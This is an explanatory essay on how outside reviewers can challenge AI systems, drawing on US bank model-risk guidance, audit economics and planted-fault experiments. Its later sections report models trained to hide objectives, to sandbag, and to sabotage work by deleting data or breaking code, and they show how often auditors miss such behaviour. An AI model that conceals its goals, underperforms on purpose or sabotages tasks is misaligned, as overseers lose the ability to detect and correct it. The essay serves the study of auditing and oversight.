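# Can outside reviewers of AI systems show that they are able to challenge them?

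## What it means to challenge an AI model from outside

An outside review of an AI system is an examination by a person or organization outside the vendor, the company that built the system. Banks buy models that estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals buy software that flags patients whose condition may worsen, and employers buy programs that rank job applicants. Few of these buyers could build such a model themselves, and many never see its code or the data it learned from. Governments and the public are in much the same position with the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They depend on outside reviewers to examine these systems and report what is wrong with them.

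Well before the current generation of AI, US bank supervisors asked what such a reviewer needs. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published guidance on models of every kind. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its number among the Federal Reserve's supervisory letters. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

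### Incentives, competence and influence

The supervisors were concerned about "model risk", the harm that follows when a bank relies on a model with errors or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Their remedy was "effective challenge", which the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. By this definition, a critic who is right but ignored has not provided effective challenge.

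The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) lists incentives, competence and influence as the three conditions for effective challenge. To see how they differ, suppose a lender buys a credit model that works well overall but badly underestimates how often self-employed borrowers default.

A reviewer's incentives are what it stands to gain or lose by finding a fault. The supervisors thought incentives to challenge a model were stronger where reviewers work separately from the people who built it, and where pay and company culture reward criticism. They wanted validation (checking whether a model performs as expected for a stated use, and where it fails) to be done by people with no stake in the result. They were wary even of the staff who use a model every day, since users seldom dispute a result that favours them. In the lender's case, the condition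 fails if the reviewer is a consultancy that hopes to review the vendor's future products, and so reports the problem with self-employed borrowers as a minor observation late in its report.

A competent reviewer needs more than mathematics. The supervisors asked for technical skill and familiarity with the line of business and the model's intended use, and they warned against treating the model's developer as the only source of information. Suppose the lender hires a statistician with no ties to the vendor and no experience of lending. The statistician measures accuracy across all borrowers and finds it good, but doesn't think to check the self-employed separately. A loan officer would have thought of this immediately, because self-employed borrowers' incomes vary a lot from year to year.

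Influence is the power to get a finding acted on. Inside a bank, it comes from explicit authority, stature and the backing of senior managers. In the lender's case, a third reviewer would lack influence if they found the fault and put it on page one of their report, but the report went to a project manager who had already promised a launch date, and the model went live unchanged.

In the 2011 text, the Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested that a bank judge its reviewers by how clearly they document their work, which problems they raise and what management does about them. They wrote that influence may show in "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. They assigned internal audit to assess the objectivity, competence and standing of the people doing the validation. These tests are sensible but incomplete. A record of corrected models is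 good evidence that managers listen to the reviewers, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers are competent, because it leaves out the faults they missed.

### What the 2026 replacement changed

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the term "effective challenge" but words the conditions differently. The people who provide this challenge should have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change.

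Replacing incentives with independence narrows the idea somewhat, because a reviewer can be independent of the model's builders and still have little reason to look hard. In 2011 the supervisors treated independence as one way to get incentives right, alongside pay and culture. The new text omits pay and culture, although the agencies do mention misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest. It also omits the expectation that banks review each model at least once a year and the suggestion that a record of changed models can demonstrate influence.

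The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" and not on the organisation chart. The change is smaller than it may look, since banks were already supposed to judge independence by actions and outcomes under the 2011 text. The principle helps outside reviewers, who are not part of the bank's organisation. But it also makes them harder to assess, because judging rigour requires understanding the work, not just looking up a reporting line, and the agencies do not explain how to measure it.

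Two further changes limit the guidance's reach. First, the agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Second, they exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a generative chatbot that answers customers' questions about the same loans. The agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls for the chatbot.

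The *American Banker* commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI for themselves. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) partly addressed this by giving its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. (The framework uses "Super Intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI of all kinds.) Its sixteen components include independent challenge and vendor risk, and it allows that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. The document uses "may" throughout, and the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that it creates no enforceable requirements. The firm also notes that banks may adjust how independent their checks are to how much they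 rely on other companies' models. This allowance is realistic, but it weakens the expectation of independence where the bank knows least about the model.

### Models whose workings the buyer never sees

Both versions of the guidance cover models that a bank buys. In the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods private, but they maintain that the same principles apply. They expect the bank, through its own staff or an outside party, to understand the model's design, its conceptual soundness, the data behind it and its performance, and then to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes.

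In the more detailed 2011 text, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require evidence from the vendor of how it had built the model, along with test results and a plain statement of where the product might not work. If the vendor did not share the code, the regulators expected banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Benchmarking means comparing the output with that of another model or data source. Both can reveal odd behaviour from the outside, but they don't explain its cause.

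The agencies want the bank to understand development data that they acknowledge the vendor may decline to share, and their guidance applies to banks, not vendors. A large bank can refuse to sign until the vendor shares the data, but a small one probably cannot. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the traditional approach as holding the bank responsible for the risks its vendors create. The OCC had just asked the public about the difficulties smaller banks face in overseeing large technology suppliers, and Covington thought the agency might be interested in regulating such suppliers more directly.

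### Where an outsider's influence comes from

A bank's own validation staff work inside the institution that decides whether to use the model. Under the 2011 guidance, they had explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to someone senior, and the bank's risk-control staff could restrict a model's use. An outsider has no such authority within the vendor and needs another source of influence. A contract can require the vendor to fix serious faults before it receives payment. A regulator can order a correction or keep a product off the market. A large customer can threaten to leave. A researcher with none of these powers can publish the findings and hope that embarrassment leads the vendor to act.

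A buyer's own team falls in between. It can stop its employer from using a model or forbid a particular use, but it cannot change the vendor's product, so the fault may remain for every other customer.

The main kinds of reviewer differ in who relies on them and in where their influence comes from.

| Reviewer | Who relies on its findings | How it can get a fault fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The managers and board of the client, which may be the vendor or a buyer; sometimes the vendor's customers | The terms of its contract and the client's willingness to act |
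| Certification body, which checks a product or company against a published standard | Buyers and insurers who cannot run tests themselves | It can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Specialist non-profit, such as METR, which tests highly capable models | Developers, policymakers and other researchers | Agreement with the developer, or publication |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and regulators, and the developers whose models it tests | Advice to government and to developers; legal powers, where a legislature has granted them |
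| Buyer's own team | The buyer's management and, in banking, its supervisors | It can limit the use of the model or advise against buying it |
| Uninvited researcher, such as an academic or a journalist | The public and the people whom the model's decisions affect | Publication |

An organization that hires outside reviewers still needs its own expertise. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC expected any bank that used outside reviewers to agree on a written scope of work and to name someone on its own staff who could understand and evaluate the results. A bank without the skill to judge a model may well be unable to tell whether its reviewer is competent.

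Developers of the most capable AI models have most of the control over how outsiders can challenge them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rest on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments. They know these arrangements at first hand, but their organisations would gain from the deeper access that the paper recommends. Researchers who test a company's product uninvited avoid the contract but may risk legal trouble, and the paper recommends that policymakers and developers protect those who act in good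 faith.

### Four kinds of access

What a reviewer can find depends heavily on what the vendor lets them see. With black-box access, the reviewer can only submit inputs to the system and read its outputs. This is enough to catch a hiring program that scores the same application lower when the name changes from a man's to a woman's, because the reviewer can submit both versions many times and compare the scores.

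Grey-box access also lets reviewers see some of the system's workings, such as the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. If a medical model picks the right diagnosis in a multiple-choice test, its written reasoning might show that it eliminated options by their phrasing and made little use of the symptoms. A reviewer who saw only the answers would miss this. But written reasoning doesn't fully explain how a model reaches its answer, so reasoning that looks sound is weaker evidence than reasoning that is plainly bad.

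With white-box access, the reviewer has the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and can observe its internal activity as it runs. If someone has tampered with a coding model so that it inserts a security hole whenever a request contains a particular phrase, a reviewer limited to queries would have to hit on that phrase by chance. A reviewer with the weights can also look for unusual internal patterns or train a copy further to draw out the hidden behaviour, though neither method is certain to work.

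Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, internal documents, logs and special test versions. A hospital's reviewer might learn from a vendor's records that it measured its software's accuracy on patients whose files it had also used for training. The advertised figure would then partly reflect memorization, which full access to the weights might never have revealed. The four kinds of access therefore have no simple ranking, and a reviewer may need documents more than weights. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors a mixture of access, from model internals and training processes to governance records and staff interviews, with more access when readers want more confidence in the result. They consider the two highest of their four proposed levels of assurance unachievable for now, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the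 company. They add that a conclusion about a constantly changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

In the lender's case, only the reviewer without influence put the fault plainly in writing. The consultancy hoping for future work and the statistician who did not know the business would each have submitted a clean report, one that states no serious fault. A reviewer with none of these weaknesses would also have submitted a clean report if the model had been sound.

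How much an outside reviewer's report should raise confidence in an AI system depends on how likely the reviewer was to catch a serious fault if there was one. Buyers seldom know this, because someone who receives a single report usually has only the document and the reviewer's name. A bank that employs its own reviewers can also look at what they have found in the past.

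## What a clean report can tell a reader, in theory

Investors who read an audit opinion cannot watch the auditor at work, so accounting researchers faced this problem long before anyone reviewed AI models. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions in the field. DeFond and Zhang proposed the other in 2014: "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". Their definition covers more of what auditors do, but DeAngelo's divides the work into steps that researchers can quantify. DeAngelo meant the probability as the market judges it, which can be wrong.

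### Finding, reporting and fixing

For an AI model, it makes sense to add a third step, the chance that a reported fault leads to a change. The three steps then roughly match the US bank supervisors' conditions for effective challenge. Finding a fault takes competence, reporting it takes the right incentives, and getting it fixed takes influence.

A strong reviewer might find 80% of serious faults, report 90% of those and get half of the reported ones fixed. The chance that a given serious fault gets fixed is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36%. If a weak reviewer finds 30%, reports 60% of those and also gets half of the reported ones fixed, the chance is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9%. These figures are illustrative, but researchers have measured some real detection rates by planting faults in models.

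Because the three rates are multiplied, a figure near zero in one keeps the overall rate near zero, however high the other two are. Multiplying them also shows which improvements would help most. If better incentives led the weak reviewer to report 90% of the faults they found, their overall rate would rise from 9% to only 13.5%. Training them to find 80% of faults, without changing their incentives, would raise it to 24%.

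In practice the steps are connected, because a reviewer who would rather not report a fault can avoid looking very hard for one. Poor incentives can therefore lower the detection rate as well. That rate also varies within a single method. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a language model does better on published test questions than on other versions of the same questions, a sign that it may have seen the published ones in training. With 200 questions, the audit detects a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time. On one set of school mathematics problems, it detects a five-point advantage only about half the time. With fewer than 200 questions, a safeguard in the method prevents it from detecting anything, so a clean result is worthless.

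Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a similar formula to audits of AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. They multiply the chance that an auditor catches a fault the agent missed by the chance that the auditor reports it. The result is set to zero if someone could have altered the records that would reveal the fault. They put the chance of reporting at 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm that the company under review pays, and 1.0 for an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays.

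In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's examples, an agent that checks invoices overlooks a duplicate. An internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family has a 5.9% chance of catching and reporting it. The chance is only 8.9% for an outside firm with the same tools, because its agent tends to miss what the first one missed. It is 60% for an internal team with different tools, including a fixed rule-based check. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose their inputs and did not measure them, so these figures are not evidence about real auditors. But the example does show that hiring an independent reviewer achieves little if that reviewer cannot detect the fault.

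### Working out the remaining risk

A buyer wants to know how likely a model is to have a serious fault, given that a reviewer has cleared it. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the answer, and the buyer can work it out by counting.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 30% have a serious fault and reviewers never raise a false alarm, so all 700 sound models receive clean reports. The strong reviewer finds and reports 72% of faults (0.8 × 0.9), which leaves 84 of the 300 faulty models with clean reports. About 11% of this reviewer's 784 clean reports are therefore wrong. The weak reviewer finds and reports only 18% of faults (0.3 × 0.6) and clears 246 faulty models, so about 26% of its 946 clean reports are wrong.

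A clean report from the strong reviewer therefore cuts the buyer's risk from 30% to 11%, and one from the weak reviewer cuts it to 26%, even if the two reports are identical. Influence matters for the 216 models with critical reports, half of which the vendors would fix, but it does not affect these figures because the buyer is asking about the model as the reviewer saw it.

The risk that remains after a clean report also depends on how common serious faults were to begin with, which buyers rarely know. If 60% of models had a serious fault, a clean report from the strong reviewer would leave a risk of 30%, the same as for an unreviewed model in the first example. If only 5% had one, even the weak reviewer's clean reports would be right about 96% of the time, but someone who cleared every model without examining it would be right 95% of the time.

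This complicates a reassuring finding about company accounts. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, conclude that US audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate, although the chair of the country's audit regulator had called a 46% deficiency rate in inspections "unacceptably high". Both may be right. Where few companies seriously misstate their accounts, most clean opinions will be correct however well or badly the auditor worked. (The prospect of an audit may, of course, be one reason why so few companies misstate them.)

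Real reviewers do raise false alarms. If the strong reviewer wrongly criticised one sound model in five, the risk left after a clean report would rise only from 11% to 13%. Critical reports would become much less reliable, with 216 right and 140 wrong. Vendors could then plausibly dismiss any one of them, and the reviewer would lose influence. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish their false-alarm rate beside their detection rate, because a tool could detect every fault by flagging everything.

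### Shopping for a clean report

The calculations so far assume that the buyer sees every report. In opinion shopping, a vendor seeks out the reviewer most likely to be favourable, or publishes only the favourable report. Suppose the vendor of a faulty model hires three strong reviewers and publishes only clean reports. The reviewers work independently, and each has a 72% chance of finding and reporting the fault. The chance that all three do so is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 37%, so the vendor has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean report. With a single reviewer who was just as able and honest, the chance would be 28%.

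If the vendor had to publish all three reports, the same work would be far more informative. The table shows the risk that remains for a buyer who initially put the risk at 30% and knows how the vendor chose what to publish.

| What the vendor publishes | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| The only report, clean, from a strong reviewer | 11% |
| The only report, clean, from a weak reviewer | 26% |
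| One clean report, after hiring three strong reviewers | 21% |
| One clean report, after hiring three weak reviewers | 30% |
| Three clean reports from independent strong reviewers | 1% |
| Three clean reports from strong reviewers who miss exactly the same faults | 11% |

Most of these figures for three reviewers assume independence, that is, that one reviewer's failure to report a fault makes the others no more likely to fail. Reviewers who share test sets, software or training break that assumption, which makes opinion shopping less effective but also makes honest second opinions less useful. In the extreme case, where all three miss exactly the same faults, hiring three gives the vendor no better chance of a clean report than hiring one, and three clean reports are no stronger evidence than one.

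In most real cases, two reviewers' misses are neither independent nor identical. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For two strong reviewers who each fail to report 28% of faults, the chance is 8% with no correlation, 18% with a correlation of 0.5 and 28% with a correlation of 1.

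Correlations of roughly this size do occur among AI models, which reviewers often use to grade the outputs they collect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On 1,000 pairs from the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Labelling sentence pairs is very different from auditing a product, and newer models have replaced several of the nine, so the exact figures may not carry over.

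People also tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, and some faults in AI models are probably hard for everybody to find.

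A vendor can get a similar effect from a single reviewer by submitting many versions of its product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 scores is partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good that variant is.

### Economic models of paid certifiers

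Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings. The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, and in 2007 and 2008 many investments with top ratings collapsed. In AI reviews, too, the company under review often chooses and pays its reviewer, an arrangement called "auditee pays".

In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp explained how ratings can be inflated without dishonesty. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast, and the issuer can shop among them for the best one. Forecasts for a simple product hardly differ, so the issuer gains little by shopping, but forecasts for a complex product vary more, and the best one may be far too high. Suppose three reviewers estimate the accuracy of an AI model that is 80% accurate. If their estimates are 79%, 80% and 81%, the vendor can advertise 81%, but if they are 70%, 80% and 90%, the vendor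 can advertise 90%. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping became worthwhile only as products grew more complex. Reviewers of general-purpose AI models also have plenty of room to disagree.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) also allows for agencies that lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment and then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and it never pays for a bad one. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If an investment fails and investors discover that the agency lied, they ignore that agency from then on.

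The agency inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the future business it would lose. Trusting investors make inflated ratings more likely, because they let the agency charge more for a good rating. If agencies inflate ratings, the market works worse than it would with no ratings, because trusting investors buy too much and the rest, who learn nothing from the rating, don't buy.

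Two honest rating agencies produce more information than one, but they also give the issuer a second chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency serves the market better than two honest competitors when a large enough share of investors are trusting, since only those investors are misled when issuers shop for ratings. They also find that two honest competitors serve the market better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

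The economists recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating and that agencies publish every rating. Paying upfront removes the agency's reward for giving a good rating, and publishing every rating stops issuers from shopping for the best one. But an agency that already has its money may do as little work as possible, so they also want a regulator to oversee its methods. In DeAngelo's terms, a payment rule that makes reviewers more willing to report faults could also make them less likely to find any. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Economists have already tested some alternatives in field trials.

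### When reputation keeps a reviewer honest

Suppose a reviewer who thinks they have found a fault is right 80% of the time, and a faulty model has a 25% chance of failing publicly. If the reviewer keeps quiet, the chance of exposure is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. Reporting the fault is then more profitable only if the future business at risk is worth more than five times the fee. If every client pays the same fee and all of them would leave a disgraced reviewer, the reviewer needs at least six other clients.

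DeAngelo argued in the 1981 paper that auditors with more clients have more to lose by failing to report a breach they have discovered in one client's records, according to the abstract on SciSpace, a database of research papers. A consultancy with fifty small clients therefore has a strong incentive to report, but a specialist that depends on three large AI developers lacks it and would have to rely on its staff's integrity or fear of the law. Similarly, in the model by Bolton and colleagues, agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for large issuers and repeat issuers.

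Reputation is also a weak incentive when faults surface late or never. If a faulty model had only a 5% chance of failing publicly, the business at risk would have to be worth more than 25 times the fee. A biased hiring program might never fail publicly, because rejected applicants see only their own rejections. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they call "somewhat extreme". That assumption is even less realistic for AI, where the vendor may have changed the model many times before anyone notices the harm.

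A good record does not guarantee honesty either. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds a reputation with accurate ratings, then exploits that reputation by selling inflated ratings. The temptation grows when future business looks poor, for instance near the end of a boom.

Refusing payment does not fully solve the problem, because developers still control access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing it. A non-profit that takes no fee but needs access for its next review has much the same reason to go easy on a developer as a paid reviewer does. Who decides on the reviewer's next job may matter more than whether the reviewer is paid. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes auditors chosen by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection",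 while publicly appointed auditors have to win reappointment through quality. The paper presents these as idealised types and acknowledges that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of their own, such as consulting work.

### Why a good vendor might want a strict reviewer

Vendors sometimes have a reason to choose a strong reviewer voluntarily. In the example with 1,000 models, a model with a clean report has an 11% chance of being faulty if the report comes from the strong reviewer and a 26% chance if it comes from the weak one, so buyers should pay more for a model that the strong reviewer has cleared. A vendor with a sound model loses nothing by choosing the strong reviewer, because the model will pass either way. If all 700 vendors of sound models did this, only faulty models would be left for the weak reviewer, and buyers would learn to treat that reviewer's clean reports as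 a warning.

For this to work, buyers must be able to tell the reviewers apart. In the US, a regulator inspects company auditors. Erinc, in a doctoral essay with Angela Pettinicchio, found that clients prefer auditors who do better in these inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors".

Buyers must also care about the difference. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, addresses the objection that certificates may change nothing if buyers don't care enough. It answers that certificates in other sectors became influential because of the market and policy conditions around them. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality* traces the natural demand for company audits to agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when managers serve their own interests. Demand for strict reviews of a hiring program may be much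 weaker, because the applicants whom a fault would harm do not choose the program.

False alarms weaken the argument further. If a strict reviewer wrongly criticises one sound model in five, even a vendor with a sound model may prefer a lenient reviewer. Many vendors also cannot be sure that their model is sound. A vendor in doubt can hire the strict reviewer privately and go to a more lenient one if the result is bad. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, whose work Bolton and colleagues summarise, found that sellers may try the most demanding certifier first when they can hide a failure. A buyer who sees only the lenient reviewer's clean report would not know that the strict one had found a fault.

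## Experiments in which reviewers search for planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so it is hard to measure what share of them a reviewer finds. In a planted-fault test, the organisers build a fault into a model, keep it secret from the reviewers and check whether the reviewers' report describes it. This is the most direct evidence of competence available, because the organisers know the answer and can count misses as well as successes.

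### A model with a concealed objective

The best-known test of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, starts from a weakness in how developers train chatbots. A second AI system, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers as a human judge might, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

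The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on fake articles, abstracts and company memos that described the mistakes as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. It also exploited the other five, which was good evidence that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it to hide this objective when questioned. The finished model might add chocolate to a sushi recipe and, if a user asked why, give a vague explanation about depth of flavour.

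Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They had about a day to explore freely. After that, the organisers would point out one odd habit (the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself) and ask for its cause and a list of related behaviours. To pass, a team had to trace the habit to the reward models' supposed mistakes and list more than 90% of them.

Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was a fake document. The organisers asked one of these teams not to use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into "features" that people can interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

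| Team | Access | Outcome | Time until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 hours, by one researcher |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 11 hours (31 researcher-hours) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 6 hours (10 researcher-hours) |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | Stopped after more than 14 hours (over 70 researcher-hours) |

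All three successful teams won by finding the fake documents. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active and found one that led to the documents. Team 2 began by chatting with the model and cataloguing its oddities, and reached a similar feature much later. Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's answer for it, so that the answer seemed to open with private notes about what not to mention. The model's continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, both of which the team could search for in the data. (It actually got there slightly sooner by searching for a fictional name that kept recurring, an accident of how an AI model had written the documents.)

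Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy, or eagerness to please, at 8.5 out of 10. But the team never worked out the cause, and it identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

Team 1's time of 90 minutes is less impressive than it looks, because it is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team, and the organisers split them after one member in New York found the documents before most colleagues in California were awake.

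### Access and skill

Anthropic concluded in its summary of the experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), that access to training data "proved crucial". The team without the data also consisted of different people, so the data may not account for the whole difference in results. But other details support the conclusion. Team 3 had the weights and never used them, so queries and training data were enough. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using Team 1's sentence, brought up a fake document as the twentieth result. In this experiment, outside-the-box access to the training data mattered more than white-box access to the weights.

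Skill still mattered, since Team 2 had the same access as Team 1 but needed about twenty times as many researcher-hours. The task was possible with queries alone, because the model would describe the fictional Oxford study and list all 52 mistakes if someone asked about it by name, but Team 4 had no way of knowing that there was a study to ask about. Without the data, it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly. Seventy hours of work by capable people did not make up for the missing data, so a reviewer's failure under black-box access may reveal little about the reviewer's skill. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams.

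In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the test model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same fake documents but a simpler training method. Two query techniques that had drawn information about the secret from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts produced almost nothing from the new one after it was trained to conceal the secret. This makes black-box review look even weaker against a model thoroughly trained to conceal a fault. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the supposed mistakes, but they ran no blind game, so they don't know whether it would have helped a team that was still looking for the answer. The rebuilt model is useful for trying out tools, but it cannot test a reviewer who has read about it.

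Black-box access can be enough to find planted faults in much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 faulty copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, examined every model three times through queries alone and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts, typically in about 15 minutes.

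The two results probably differ largely because a reviewer can systematically vary 25 inputs but not everything a person might type to a chatbot. This is encouraging for buyers of credit models and hospital software, which often resemble the stroke models more than they resemble Claude. Expensive AI may not be necessary, since a conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three kinds of fault found all 24.

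GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, so a hospital that received such a review would get the right answer as one item in a long list. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described things that the researchers could not find in the model.

### Tests that include sound models

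A fair test also needs sound models, so that it can measure false alarms as well as misses. The UK AI Security Institute included them in a test of whether reviewers can detect "sandbagging", when a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, of which two hid abilities and three were sound but had distracting quirks. A second team spent 160 person-hours on them, with access to the models' internal activity, and classified only one correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classifying all three sound ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

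Anthropic had a better result when it tested its own pre-release checks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two models that had not been trained to do so. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits read the most suspicious ones. Within two hours, the researcher had classified all five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this about 3% of the time.

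The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, whereas the UK team faced models built to fool it. Someone reading that a reviewer "passed a blind test" would need to know whether the models were built to avoid detection.

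The largest of these tests, by number of human reviewers, concerned research records rather than models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions that led to false conclusions. Twenty-five people performed 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, the full record and help from AI tools, and they could run their own experiments.

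Auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged records from honest ones. Given one of each, an auditor would rate the sabotaged record as more suspicious 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which is well within the margin of error. Auditors fully identified a planted fault in 17% of the cases where they could have done so. For 16 of the 33 faults, no auditor made even a partial identification.

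In one record with three serious faults, four of five auditors identified the same one, and none of them found the other two. Finding something wrong is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has found everything important. A second audit helped. On a scale that gives half credit for a partial answer, a single audit averaged 22% and the best of two audits averaged 34%, compared with about 39% if the auditors' misses had been independent.

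### AI agents as reviewers

People cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, and it is very hard to recruit enough experts for reliable statistics, but an AI agent can start afresh hundreds of times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early guesses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the figure to 42%. Anthropic had developed this agent on the same game it used to test it, so both scores may be too high. Another agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to see them.

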